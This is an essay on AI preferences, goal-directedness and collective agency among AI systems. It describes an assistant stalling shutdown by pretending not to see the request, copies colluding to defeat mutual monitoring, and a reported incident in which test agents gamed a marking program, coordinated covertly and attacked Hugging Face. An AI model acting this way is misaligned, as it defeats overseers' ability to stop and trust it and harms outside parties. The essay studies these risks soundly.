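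These answers are coherent, and the trend with size fits Bales's weaker prediction. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later fit less well, because they followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. On a simple hyperbolic curve, a delay of *n* months divides the value of money by *n* + 1. A model that followed it would prefer $1,000 now (worth 1,000) to $1,500 next month (worth 750), but it would prefer $1,500 in thirteen months (about 107) to $1,000 in twelve (about 77). If it used the same curve each time it was asked, it would plan to wait for the larger sum and then change its mind when the smaller one came due, which an agent with one fixed utility function doesn't do.

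### Ties, wording and characters

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to choose the option labeled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference. They therefore average the choices over both orders of the options and count these cases as ties, which makes the utilities fit much better.

But a tie differs from a gap, as the mother's job offer showed. Suppose a model has to choose between a kayak and a horse, and it picks option A whichever of them is listed as A. We could add $10 to the kayak and ask again in both orders. If the model had been indifferent, it should now choose the kayak each time. If it still picks A each time, its preferences have a gap. Averaging over the two orders would show an even split both before and after the $10 was added, and a fitted utility with enough random variation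 would easily accommodate that. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) contains 146 ladders of outcomes that would suit such a test, since each rung should be slightly better than the one below.

The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions within pages of computer code. Larger changes of wording can matter a great deal. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study that had asked models whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley saves several people but kills one. Different versions of the prompt, one of which reversed the order, produced effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. These models didn't give coherent answers about the trolley, unless the new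 wording changed the question. It may have, since a model might refuse to advise someone to pull a lever for reasons unrelated to how it ranks the outcomes.

Models are also inconsistent when asked for numbers instead of choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether six models' numerical answers to different kinds of question came from one utility function measured in dollars. All six failed, and changing the kind of question sometimes reversed which of two offers ranked higher. However, the test is stricter than the axioms, since a person who cares less about $100 after winning a lottery can fail it while satisfying every axiom.

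The utilities also depend on which character the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various politicians by starting the prompt with a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden." The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's, but only 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. Each character may be coherent, but the model has no single utility function that covers them all. A defender can reply that most users meet only the helpful assistant, so that character's utilities are the ones that matter. That is reasonable for predicting ordinary use, but it attributes the preferences to the character rather than to the trained model.

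### From answers to action

An agent's preferences should affect what it does as well as what it says it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Other models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome had been promised for each.

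| What differed between the two prompts | Entry judged | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome at stake | Higher-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea to try hard | With the plea | 76.8% |
| The writer's role | "World-class" rather than "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause at stake | Harmful cause rather than none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. An expected-utility agent would also score 50 per cent if it didn't mind effort, because it would write its best entry every time. But these models weren't writing their best, since a plea improved their work. They might not have believed in the sponsor, but they weren't ignoring that part of the prompt, because they wrote worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful.

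Zhou and Ackerman therefore found that models gave coherent answers but did not act to match them. The models seem to behave more like someone who follows instructions, plays a role and avoids helping with harm than like someone pursuing favourite outcomes. But Zhou and Ackerman tested only the quality of written work, and they cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their refusals and their advice about donations.

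Action can also be coherent when the goal comes from the user. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has to achieve the goal in its prompt:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, and could use a noisy measuring tool any number of times. Suppose that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, that the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm, and that it actually reaches 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choice, so its score is 0.75. The definition separates effort from ability, because a model that measures poorly still scores 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its ability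 allows.

Everitt and colleagues estimated eight models' abilities by testing each skill separately. Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. All eight measured blocks fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

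This is only partly coherent action. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same from task to task, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable trait. A low score doesn't show that a model has no utility function, because it may be balancing the user's goal against something else it learned in training, such as keeping its answers short. The models date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues couldn't test reasoning models systematically because those models kept making up the results of their own actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. The agent it tested coped with changes to its surroundings that didn't make the task harder, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals could sway it.

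### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should hold an AI system to standards that suit its role, rather than try to give it the right utility function. A system can have preferences that are coherent within its job without ranking everything that might happen in the world. The standards for a system with a narrow job come from that job, and those for a general assistant come from an ideal of what a good assistant is. They think the people a system affects should negotiate its standards, and that different systems should have different ones.

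Suppose a pupil wants an AI tutor to write her essay, her parents want high marks, and her school wants her to learn. A tutor that maximised the pupil's satisfaction would write the essay. One that maximised a weighted sum of everyone's preferences might write it too, if the parents and the pupil together outweighed the school. Under the role-based proposal, pupils, parents and teachers would agree in advance on what a tutor should do. They might decide that it should give hints and correct mistakes but never write the essay, even if they still disagreed about how much marks matter.

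Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also use their proposal to criticise a common way of training models, in which people compare two answers and choose the better one. They argue that this mixes up judgements about particular norms with overall preferences. For example, a rater may prefer an answer because it is polite, even though it is less accurate. Developers could ask raters separately whether an answer is accurate, polite and suitable for a tutor.

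But a role doesn't remove the need for trade-offs. If the pupil is in tears the night before an exam, the tutor has to balance kindness, honesty about her chances and the little time left. If it balances them consistently, we can describe it as giving each a weight, which amounts to a utility function for that part of the job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept this, because they object to a single scale for everything. A tutor can weigh kindness against time without a view on how many chess games are worth a human life. The agreed standards can also exclude some options, such as writing the pupil's essay, from the weighing.

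A more serious reply is that training may produce goals that nobody intended, whatever role the developers had in mind. For example, no one asked GPT-4o to value Japanese lives above American ones. In *ricraz s shortform*, Richard Ngo argues that even ordinary moral concerns, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into subagents that care overwhelmingly about consequences. An AI tutor that had learned to care about its pupils' success might then pursue it outside the lesson, perhaps by writing to the exam board.

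This reply shows that stating a standard doesn't guarantee meeting it, and the same is true when developers write down a utility function. Further training can change what a model has learned. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions it hadn't seen. But this test again measured the model's answers, and the people a tutor affects would need to know what the tutor does.

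### An assistant asked to shut down

Suppose an AI assistant is halfway through preparing a company's accounts when its operator asks it to shut down. Finished accounts are worth 10 to the assistant and unfinished ones 0. If it shuts down, there is a 40 per cent chance that somebody else will finish them. If it stalls by pretending not to have seen the request, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will finish them itself. An expected-utility agent that cares only about the accounts will stall, because stalling has an expected utility of 9 and shutting down has an expected utility of 4. If the chance of somebody else finishing them rises to 95 per cent, it will shut down.

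An assistant that follows its role shuts down in both cases, because the operator is entitled to stop it. It might object, or leave notes for whoever takes over. An assistant with a gap in its preferences ranks neither finishing the accounts nor being shut down above the other, so it has no reason to give up even a little to avoid being shut down. Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have such gaps.

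To tell the first two assistants apart, researchers could vary who makes the request as well as what is at stake:

| | Somebody else will almost certainly finish | Probably nobody else will finish |
|---|---|---|
| The operator asks | Both shut down | Only the role-follower shuts down |
| An outsider with no authority asks | Only the outcome-maximiser shuts down | Neither shuts down |

An expected-utility agent could imitate the role-follower by giving a utility of 20 to obeying the operator. Shutting down would then score 24 and stalling 9. If the finished accounts were worth 100 instead of 10, however, shutting down would score 60 and stalling 90, so this agent would stall. An assistant for which disobeying the operator simply isn't an option would still shut down. Researchers could therefore distinguish the two by raising the stakes, much as hunger separated the two kinds of dinner guest.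 (If the utility of obedience were high enough, no realistic stakes would separate them, and for practical purposes it wouldn't matter which model was right.)

The closest existing measurement is of models' attitudes to changes in their values, not to shutdown. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their preferences between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to be more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that current models actively resist such changes, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason not to assume that models would act on their answers.

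A test of action would also have problems. An assistant that expects its developers to retrain it if it stalls may shut down now to protect its goals. The researchers would therefore need a situation in which the assistant thinks stalling would probably go unnoticed, and a capable model may recognise such a situation as a test. They would also have to check Salamon's suggestion that models imitate what people have written about AI. They could make the same request, with the same stakes, once after a conversation about gardening and once after one about films in which computers turn on their makers. If the assistant stalls only after talking about the films, neither its concern for the accounts nor its role explains why. It has more probably slipped into another character, as a model does when a prompt tells it that it is Joe Biden.

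## When do many AI systems count as one agent?

Developers now run many AI systems together, often copies of one model, which exchange messages and divide up the work. The assistant preparing a company's accounts may be part of such a group. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of AI systems as one of four routes from human-level AI to systems more capable than large organisations of people. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) worry that simple AI systems might accidentally form a larger agent with goals that none of them has, and propose a way to test whether this has happened.

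### Predicting responses to change

Jørgensen and colleagues, like Dennett, count a set of agents as one agent if treating it that way predicts what it does. They add that the prediction must cover what the set would do if somebody changed its circumstances.

The test compares two models. The detailed one contains every member and the way it chooses, while the simple one puts a single rational chooser in their place. We also need a translation that tells us what each outcome and each change in the detailed model amounts to in the simple one. The set counts as one agent if, for every change that the translation covers,

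translation of (what happens in the detailed model after the change) = what happens in the simple model after the translated change.

If more than one outcome could follow, the two models must allow the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

The single chooser is rational if its policy (its rule for what to do given what it observes) maximises its expected utility, whatever the rest of the model is like. A stone meets this condition, because anything it does maximises a constant utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would follow different policies in at least two sets of circumstances. They also allow other standards of rationality in place of maximising, so the test could in principle apply to a group with gaps in its preferences.

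### What the actor and the critic want

Many AI systems learn by a method that divides the work between an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward, and the critic is trained to predict accurately.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works this way and can either sweep or wait. Sweeping leaves the floor clean 60 per cent of the time, and waiting does so 30 per cent of the time. A clean floor earns a reward with probability 0.9 and a dirty one with probability 0.2. An accurate critic predicts 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 for sweeping and 0.41 for waiting, so the actor sweeps. If the owner swaps the two reward probabilities, so that a dirty floor is rewarded more often, the predictions become 0.48 for sweeping and 0.69 for waiting, and the actor waits.

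Neither part's objective is to get the reward. The critic does just as well with a dirty floor if it predicted that correctly, and the actor would do very well with a wildly optimistic critic. But Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for a single decision of this kind, the pair does exactly what a single agent would do to maximise reward, whatever the rewards are and whatever sweeping does to the floor. Their proof solves a puzzle from earlier research, which had examined the two parts separately and found that neither had an incentive to affect the floor, although the whole system clearly seemed to have one.

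The one-agent model has no part that corresponds to the critic. If somebody damaged the critic so that it always predicted a high reward for waiting, the robot would wait while dust piled up, and the one-agent model could not represent the fault. The model is reliable only for changes to the rewards, the floor and the robot's actions.

The expected-utility model can be used here to identify a collective agent, although critics fear that it hides such agents. A single utility function predicts how the actor and the critic respond to change, and it belongs to neither of them, which is the evidence that they form one agent.

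### Why a shared goal isn't enough

Jørgensen and colleagues also give an example in which two agents have the same utility function and still fail the test. The agents play Hi-Lo, the game Jack and Sue faced when choosing between the pub and the car park. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium, so the detailed model allows two outcomes. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the pub, so the simple model allows only that outcome.

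Jack and Sue would pass if each chose assuming that the other would adapt to the choice. Each would then go to the pub, expecting the other to follow. They would also pass if they used team reasoning. Whether two agents form a larger one therefore depends on how they reason as well as what they want.

### Parts that never adapt

Ten heaters can keep a building warm without the building wanting to stay warm. Suppose each heater switches on when its own room falls below 18 degrees, and an electrician rewires them all so that they cool the rooms instead. An agent that wanted warmth would leave them off, but these heaters will still switch on in the cold and make the rooms colder. They respond to the temperature, but they don't change their policy when their actions start to have a different effect.

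Jørgensen and colleagues prove that parts like these can't add up to a non-trivial agent. The result has three conditions:

- The one-agent model passes the test, and every change we can describe in it corresponds to some change in the detailed model.
- None of the members whose actions make up the group's choice ever changes its policy in response to a change elsewhere.
- The translation never merges different observations on which the group's choice depends.

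The last condition is there because a careless summary can make fixed parts look adaptable. Suppose the simple model records only the building's average temperature. If every room is at 18 degrees, no heater is on. If five rooms are at 14 and five are at 22, the average is still 18 but five heaters are on. An observer who saw only the average might think the building had changed its policy.

Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could help make AI systems safer. In one proposal for supervising AI, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. The method works only if the models aren't secretly cooperating, so a proof that they can't form a larger agent would be reassuring. But a capable language model readily adapts when it learns that the rules have changed, so it is unlikely to meet the second condition. The result also doesn't cover the more worrying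 case, where the parts do adapt.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Voting gives the test something more complicated to work on. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is her own country's pollution and Q is the total for all five. She gains from her own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from everyone's. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. Each country's vote depends on what the others do, so the simulation looks for pollution levels at which no country's vote would change.

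The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. Jørgensen and colleagues then made some citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate these changes into a change in each country's utility function. They tested its predictions on 500 new sets of changes against a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any change.

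| How each country votes | Improvement over the baseline | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their utility functions, payments between them remove any reason to lie, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. This makes the country a Harsanyi-style group by design, so the one-agent model was bound to fit. The first row shows only that the network learned its job well.

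The result for median voting is more informative. The country adopts the level that has as many citizens wanting more as wanting less. This rule doesn't use a utility function for the country, but a utility function still predicts the country's behaviour well. That is partly because the citizens are voting on a single number and each has one favourite level, which rules out the cycles that arose with Ruth, Sam and Tess. A country that voted on pollution, pensions and schools together might look much less like one agent.

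Under random dictatorship, the country draws one citizen at random and does what she wants. It acts on one citizen's utility function each time, but nobody can know whose until after the draw. Ngo's proposal that an agent should settle its values by random ballot has the same drawback, because outsiders would find such an agent hard to predict.

### Where to draw the boundary

To use the test, an observer has to decide what to count as members, what to count as their surroundings and which changes to consider. David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that every judgement about agency relies on choices like these. They consider properties that philosophers have thought essential to agency, such as having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal and adapting, and argue that whether a system has each one depends on a frame of reference. Similarly,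 whether a train passenger is moving depends on whether we measure against the seat or the track.

The robot vacuum cleaner's actor and critic, for example, are one agent if we consider changes to the rewards, but two things with different aims if we consider changes to the critic. Both descriptions are correct, but someone repairing the robot needs the second.

Whether a group counts as one agent is still a matter of fact once we have chosen the units and what changes. If we treat countries as the units and citizens' tastes as what changes, median voting makes a country predictable as one agent and random dictatorship doesn't. Lee and colleagues proved that we can always split an agent's probabilities into those of imaginary subagents. But we can't always combine several agents into one that responds to changes as they would.

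### Ten models and one hidden number

Researchers have begun to look for group-level behaviour in language models, though mostly with weaker tests than this one. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1 play a guessing game. Each copy names a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The copies aren't shown one another's guesses or told how many copies are playing. After each round they are told only whether the total was too high or too low.

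Players do worse in this game when they all act alike, so at least one of them has to do something different. If all ten always guess the same number, their total is a multiple of ten, so they will never hit a target of 203. If they all react in the same way to "too high", they will probably overshoot together.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first set contained only the rules. The second added a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added a persona and advice to think about what the other players might do.

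He then measured synergy, which is information that several players' guesses provide together but not separately. Suppose the next total is too high when exactly one of two players guessed above her fair share, and not otherwise. We can tell whether the next total will be too high if we know what both players did, but knowing what only one did doesn't help. Riedl compared the synergy in each group with the synergy he measured after scrambling its guesses.

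He found evidence of synergy under all three sets of instructions, but it comes from combining all the groups. The combined result is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. Taken individually, only about 3.5 per cent of the groups differed significantly from their scrambled versions on one of his main measures, when about 5 per cent should do so by chance. We can therefore draw conclusions about groups of this kind in general, but can hardly ever say that a particular group was more than the sum of its players.

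The advice to think about others made a clearer difference. In the groups that received it, and only in those, three players' guesses together helped to predict how far off the next total would be. The players in these groups also settled into more distinct roles. One, whose persona had worked with cattle, drew on its experience of "corraling" them. But three players' guesses predicted hardly more than those of the best pair among them, so the groups relied more on simple alignment than on an elaborate division of labour.

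The three kinds of group solved the puzzle about equally often. Neither synergy nor overlap between the players' information predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better. Llama 8B, a small model, usually kept overshooting. Some copies of Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, got stuck reasoning about what the others would do.

Riedl says that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thinking, since very simple systems can have it. It doesn't imply a goal either, and the groups had one only because he gave it to them. To find out whether a group pursued that goal as one agent, we would have to change something mid-game, for example by fixing one player's guess at 50, and see whether the other nine adjusted their guesses to compensate.

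### Agreement that nobody wanted

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies how groups of LLM agents settle on a word. In each round, two agents chosen at random each pick one of two words. They gain points if their words match and lose a smaller number if they don't, and they remember their recent encounters. Nearly all the groups reach a general agreement, though no one asks them to.

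A group may settle on a word its members did not initially prefer. Flint and colleagues compared four language models on eleven pairs of words, usually in groups of 24. Some groups exaggerated their members' initial preference, some developed a strong preference when their members had none, and some reversed their members' preference. Copies of Llama, for instance, initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The four models had almost the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

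Chance affects the outcome less in larger groups. In a small group, a word that happens to come up a few times early on can quickly take over. As groups of GPT-4o grew, the share of runs that ended with "African" rather than "White" rose from 63 per cent to 72, then 98, then 100. Beyond some size the result is certain, and that size was two for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another.

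This resembles the court that finds a builder liable although most of its judges think he isn't, because in both cases we can't learn the group's position by asking its members one at a time. But the court reached its verdict by applying a rule to the evidence, and it would have ruled differently on different evidence. A group of language models that drifts towards "her" is more like a ball rolling into the deeper of two hollows, since we can predict where it will end up without supposing that it wants to get there.

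The simulations also seem to rule out group agency because their members never change their policies. To study large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the models with tables that list how likely a model is to choose each word after each possible history. These tables stay the same when the scoring changes. By Jørgensen and colleagues' result, members with fixed policies can't form a non-trivial agent as long as the simple model merges nothing relevant. Real language models would read about the new scoring and might adapt to it.

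### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

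Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of unnoticed mistakes in the test. They tried to get a passing score anyway by looking for a general way to fool the program that marked their work. This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, which Wijk and colleagues think was mainly an attempt to find out how the marking worked.

The agents were surprisingly well organised. One of them became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. They also developed conventions for claiming work, asking others to wait and vetoing plans. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances of passing, to learn something useful to what they called the "collective".

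Within hours, the agents had a method of producing the answers they needed, but they kept working for days. They wrongly believed that the marking program would check how they had obtained the answers. We can explain their behaviour by attributing this belief and a desire to pass to the whole group, but attributing them to each member explains it equally well, much as the wishes of half a million shoppers explain a boycott. To show that the 700 agents formed a group agent, we would need to find something that the members' own aims don't explain.

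### Commitments without a government

The best candidate is the risks that some agents took for others. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) discusses an agent that had promised to take part in a costly experiment and wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." It then tried to postpone the experiment, but when another agent asked it to honour its commitment, it decided to do so.

An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to agree. The sacrifice may have been small, because the organisers looked for volunteers with little of their budget left. But even an agent with only a 2 per cent chance of passing has to care about something besides its own score to risk that chance. An agent that agreed may have been thinking as a member of a team. It may also have been imitating the many stories in its training data in which loyal members of a group keep their word.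 Grinbaum notes that the agents learned words such as "veto", "owner" and "commitment" from human writing, and he treats their written reasoning as a record of the reasons they gave, which may not be what caused their behaviour.

The exchange looks very much like shared agency as Gilbert describes it. One agent held another to a promise, as Sue could hold Jack to their walk, and the other accepted that it had no right to back out without the first agent's agreement. So this was more than coordination, such as drivers in Leeds all keeping to the left.

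Grinbaum thinks the result was less than a corporation but more than a collection of individuals. He calls it "the Board" and argues that it existed apart from the individual agents. Agents came and went, but projects passed from one to the next, and newcomers found rules already in place. The agents had made these rules themselves, then treated them as a higher authority. But the Board had no clear membership or settled way to make decisions, and nobody could hold it responsible for anything.

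The strongest reason to deny that the 700 were a group agent is that they had no decision procedure. The coordinator didn't govern the others, and it wasn't the main organiser of the attack. If OpenAI had offered to pass half of the agents in return for stopping, no one could have accepted on behalf of them all. Pettit's account would exclude them because they had no authorised voice. The case is closer on List's definition, because the message board held a shared picture of the situation and most of its users were working towards one result. Some of the smaller project teams, which had an owner and an agreed plan, may well qualify. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports that researchers who applied the enactive criteria concluded that current language models aren't agents even individually.

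The causal test would require experiments, because it concerns what the agents would have done in other circumstances. Researchers could repeat the situation in a safe simulation and remove the coordinator. If others promptly took over its projects, that would suggest the organisation doesn't depend on any one member. Researchers could also tell some agents that they had already passed. Agents that were cooperating only to improve their own scores should then stop, while members of a group agent should carry on until the others had passed too. Researchers could also tell just one agent that the marking program doesn't check methods. In a well-functioning group agent, the news would soon change what everyone did.

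The evidence about the incident is also limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and collected about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable, and they missed some of the agents' activity. We can still be fairly confident that the agents organised themselves, but we should be more careful about claims that hundreds of them shared a single purpose.

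Newspapers were less careful. Grinbaum quotes reports of a "swarm", a "hive mind" and a "hierarchical quasi-government". He compares them to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to sin together, so that their leader won't be punished alone. The agents never swore an oath, and their organisation grew out of thousands of small replies, requests and promises. The first message on the main board was a request for help. Grinbaum accepts that people need a story with a beginning and a main character to make sense of so many messages. But he warns that if people treat the collective as the villain, those who built and supervised the agents may escape scrutiny.

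### Are copies one agent or many?

If the 1,200 agents had all been copies of one model, someone might count them as one agent. Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* takes its name from a grove of about 47,000 aspen trees in Utah. The trees can be counted as one organism, because they are genetically identical and grow from a single root system, or as many, because cutting one down leaves the others standing.

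Kulveit thinks people who worry that an AI system might scheme or protect its goals rarely say what "it" refers to. It could be a single conversation, the character the model plays, the weights, or a whole family of similar models. This question hardly arises for humans, because each person normally has one body, one memory and one set of plans. But an AI character could persuade a user to train another model to imitate it, and it would then survive even if the original weights did not.

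Whether many AI systems count as one agent matters for any plan to have them monitor one another. Kulveit suggests trying to make your two hands fence with toothpicks. You can easily stage a fight, but a real one is almost impossible because whatever controls each hand knows too much about the other. Copies of one model might be equally poor opponents, even if they can't communicate.

We can see why from the prisoner's dilemma in which Jack and Sue got 3 each if both cooperated and 2 each if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and a lone cooperator got −1. Suppose two copies of a model play it, and each believes that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability *p*. If a copy treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, it expects 3*p* − (1 − *p*) from cooperating and 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from defecting. Cooperating is better when *p* is above five sixths. (Many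 decision theorists reject this reasoning, because a copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and each would gain by defecting whatever the other did.)

But copies that choose alike don't necessarily act as one agent. Suppose two copies have to write a report and check it. A single agent controlling both would have one write and the other check, whereas copies that only mirror each other would both write and leave the report unchecked. Riedl's groups of ten GPT-4.1 copies had the same difficulty, since they could never have reached a total of 203 by behaving identically. They developed separate roles best when he gave them different personas and told them to think about one another.

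Training could teach copies to work together in this way. One reader of Kulveit's essay pointed out that if developers train a model on large tasks that it divides among copies of itself, each copy may come to treat itself as part of something larger. It might keep the habit even when developers later assign it to check another copy's work. The reader compared the copies to patients whose brain halves no longer communicate well but still cooperate after a lifetime of practice.

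The agents in the July test treated one another as separate. One wrote, "We've found other agents!" Another had the same task as the agent that had started the main message board, and chose a name to distinguish itself from that agent. The agents also came from more than one model, so nothing in the test suggested that everyone on the board had the same weights.

The number of agents here also depends on which changes we are considering, so two people can correctly count the same system differently at the same time. Retraining a model changes every copy at once, so a developer deciding whether to retrain it can count the copies as one agent. But a new instruction changes only one conversation, so a manager with ten copies working on ten projects has ten agents to keep track of.

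Courts have to decide how many AI agents they are dealing with. *How to Count AIs* argues that when an AI system causes harm, the law must first establish which one did it, and that this is unusually hard because AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge. Even what looks like a single agent is often several instances of several models. Fourie's distinction between legal and moral agency suggests one way to make progress. A firm can own property and be a defendant in court even if philosophers never agree on whether it is a moral agent, and a court could likewise decide on practical grounds which AI system to deal with. It would need something it could identify and find again. When the investigators arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, they could still find the company, but many of the agents they had come to study had stopped running more than two weeks earlier.
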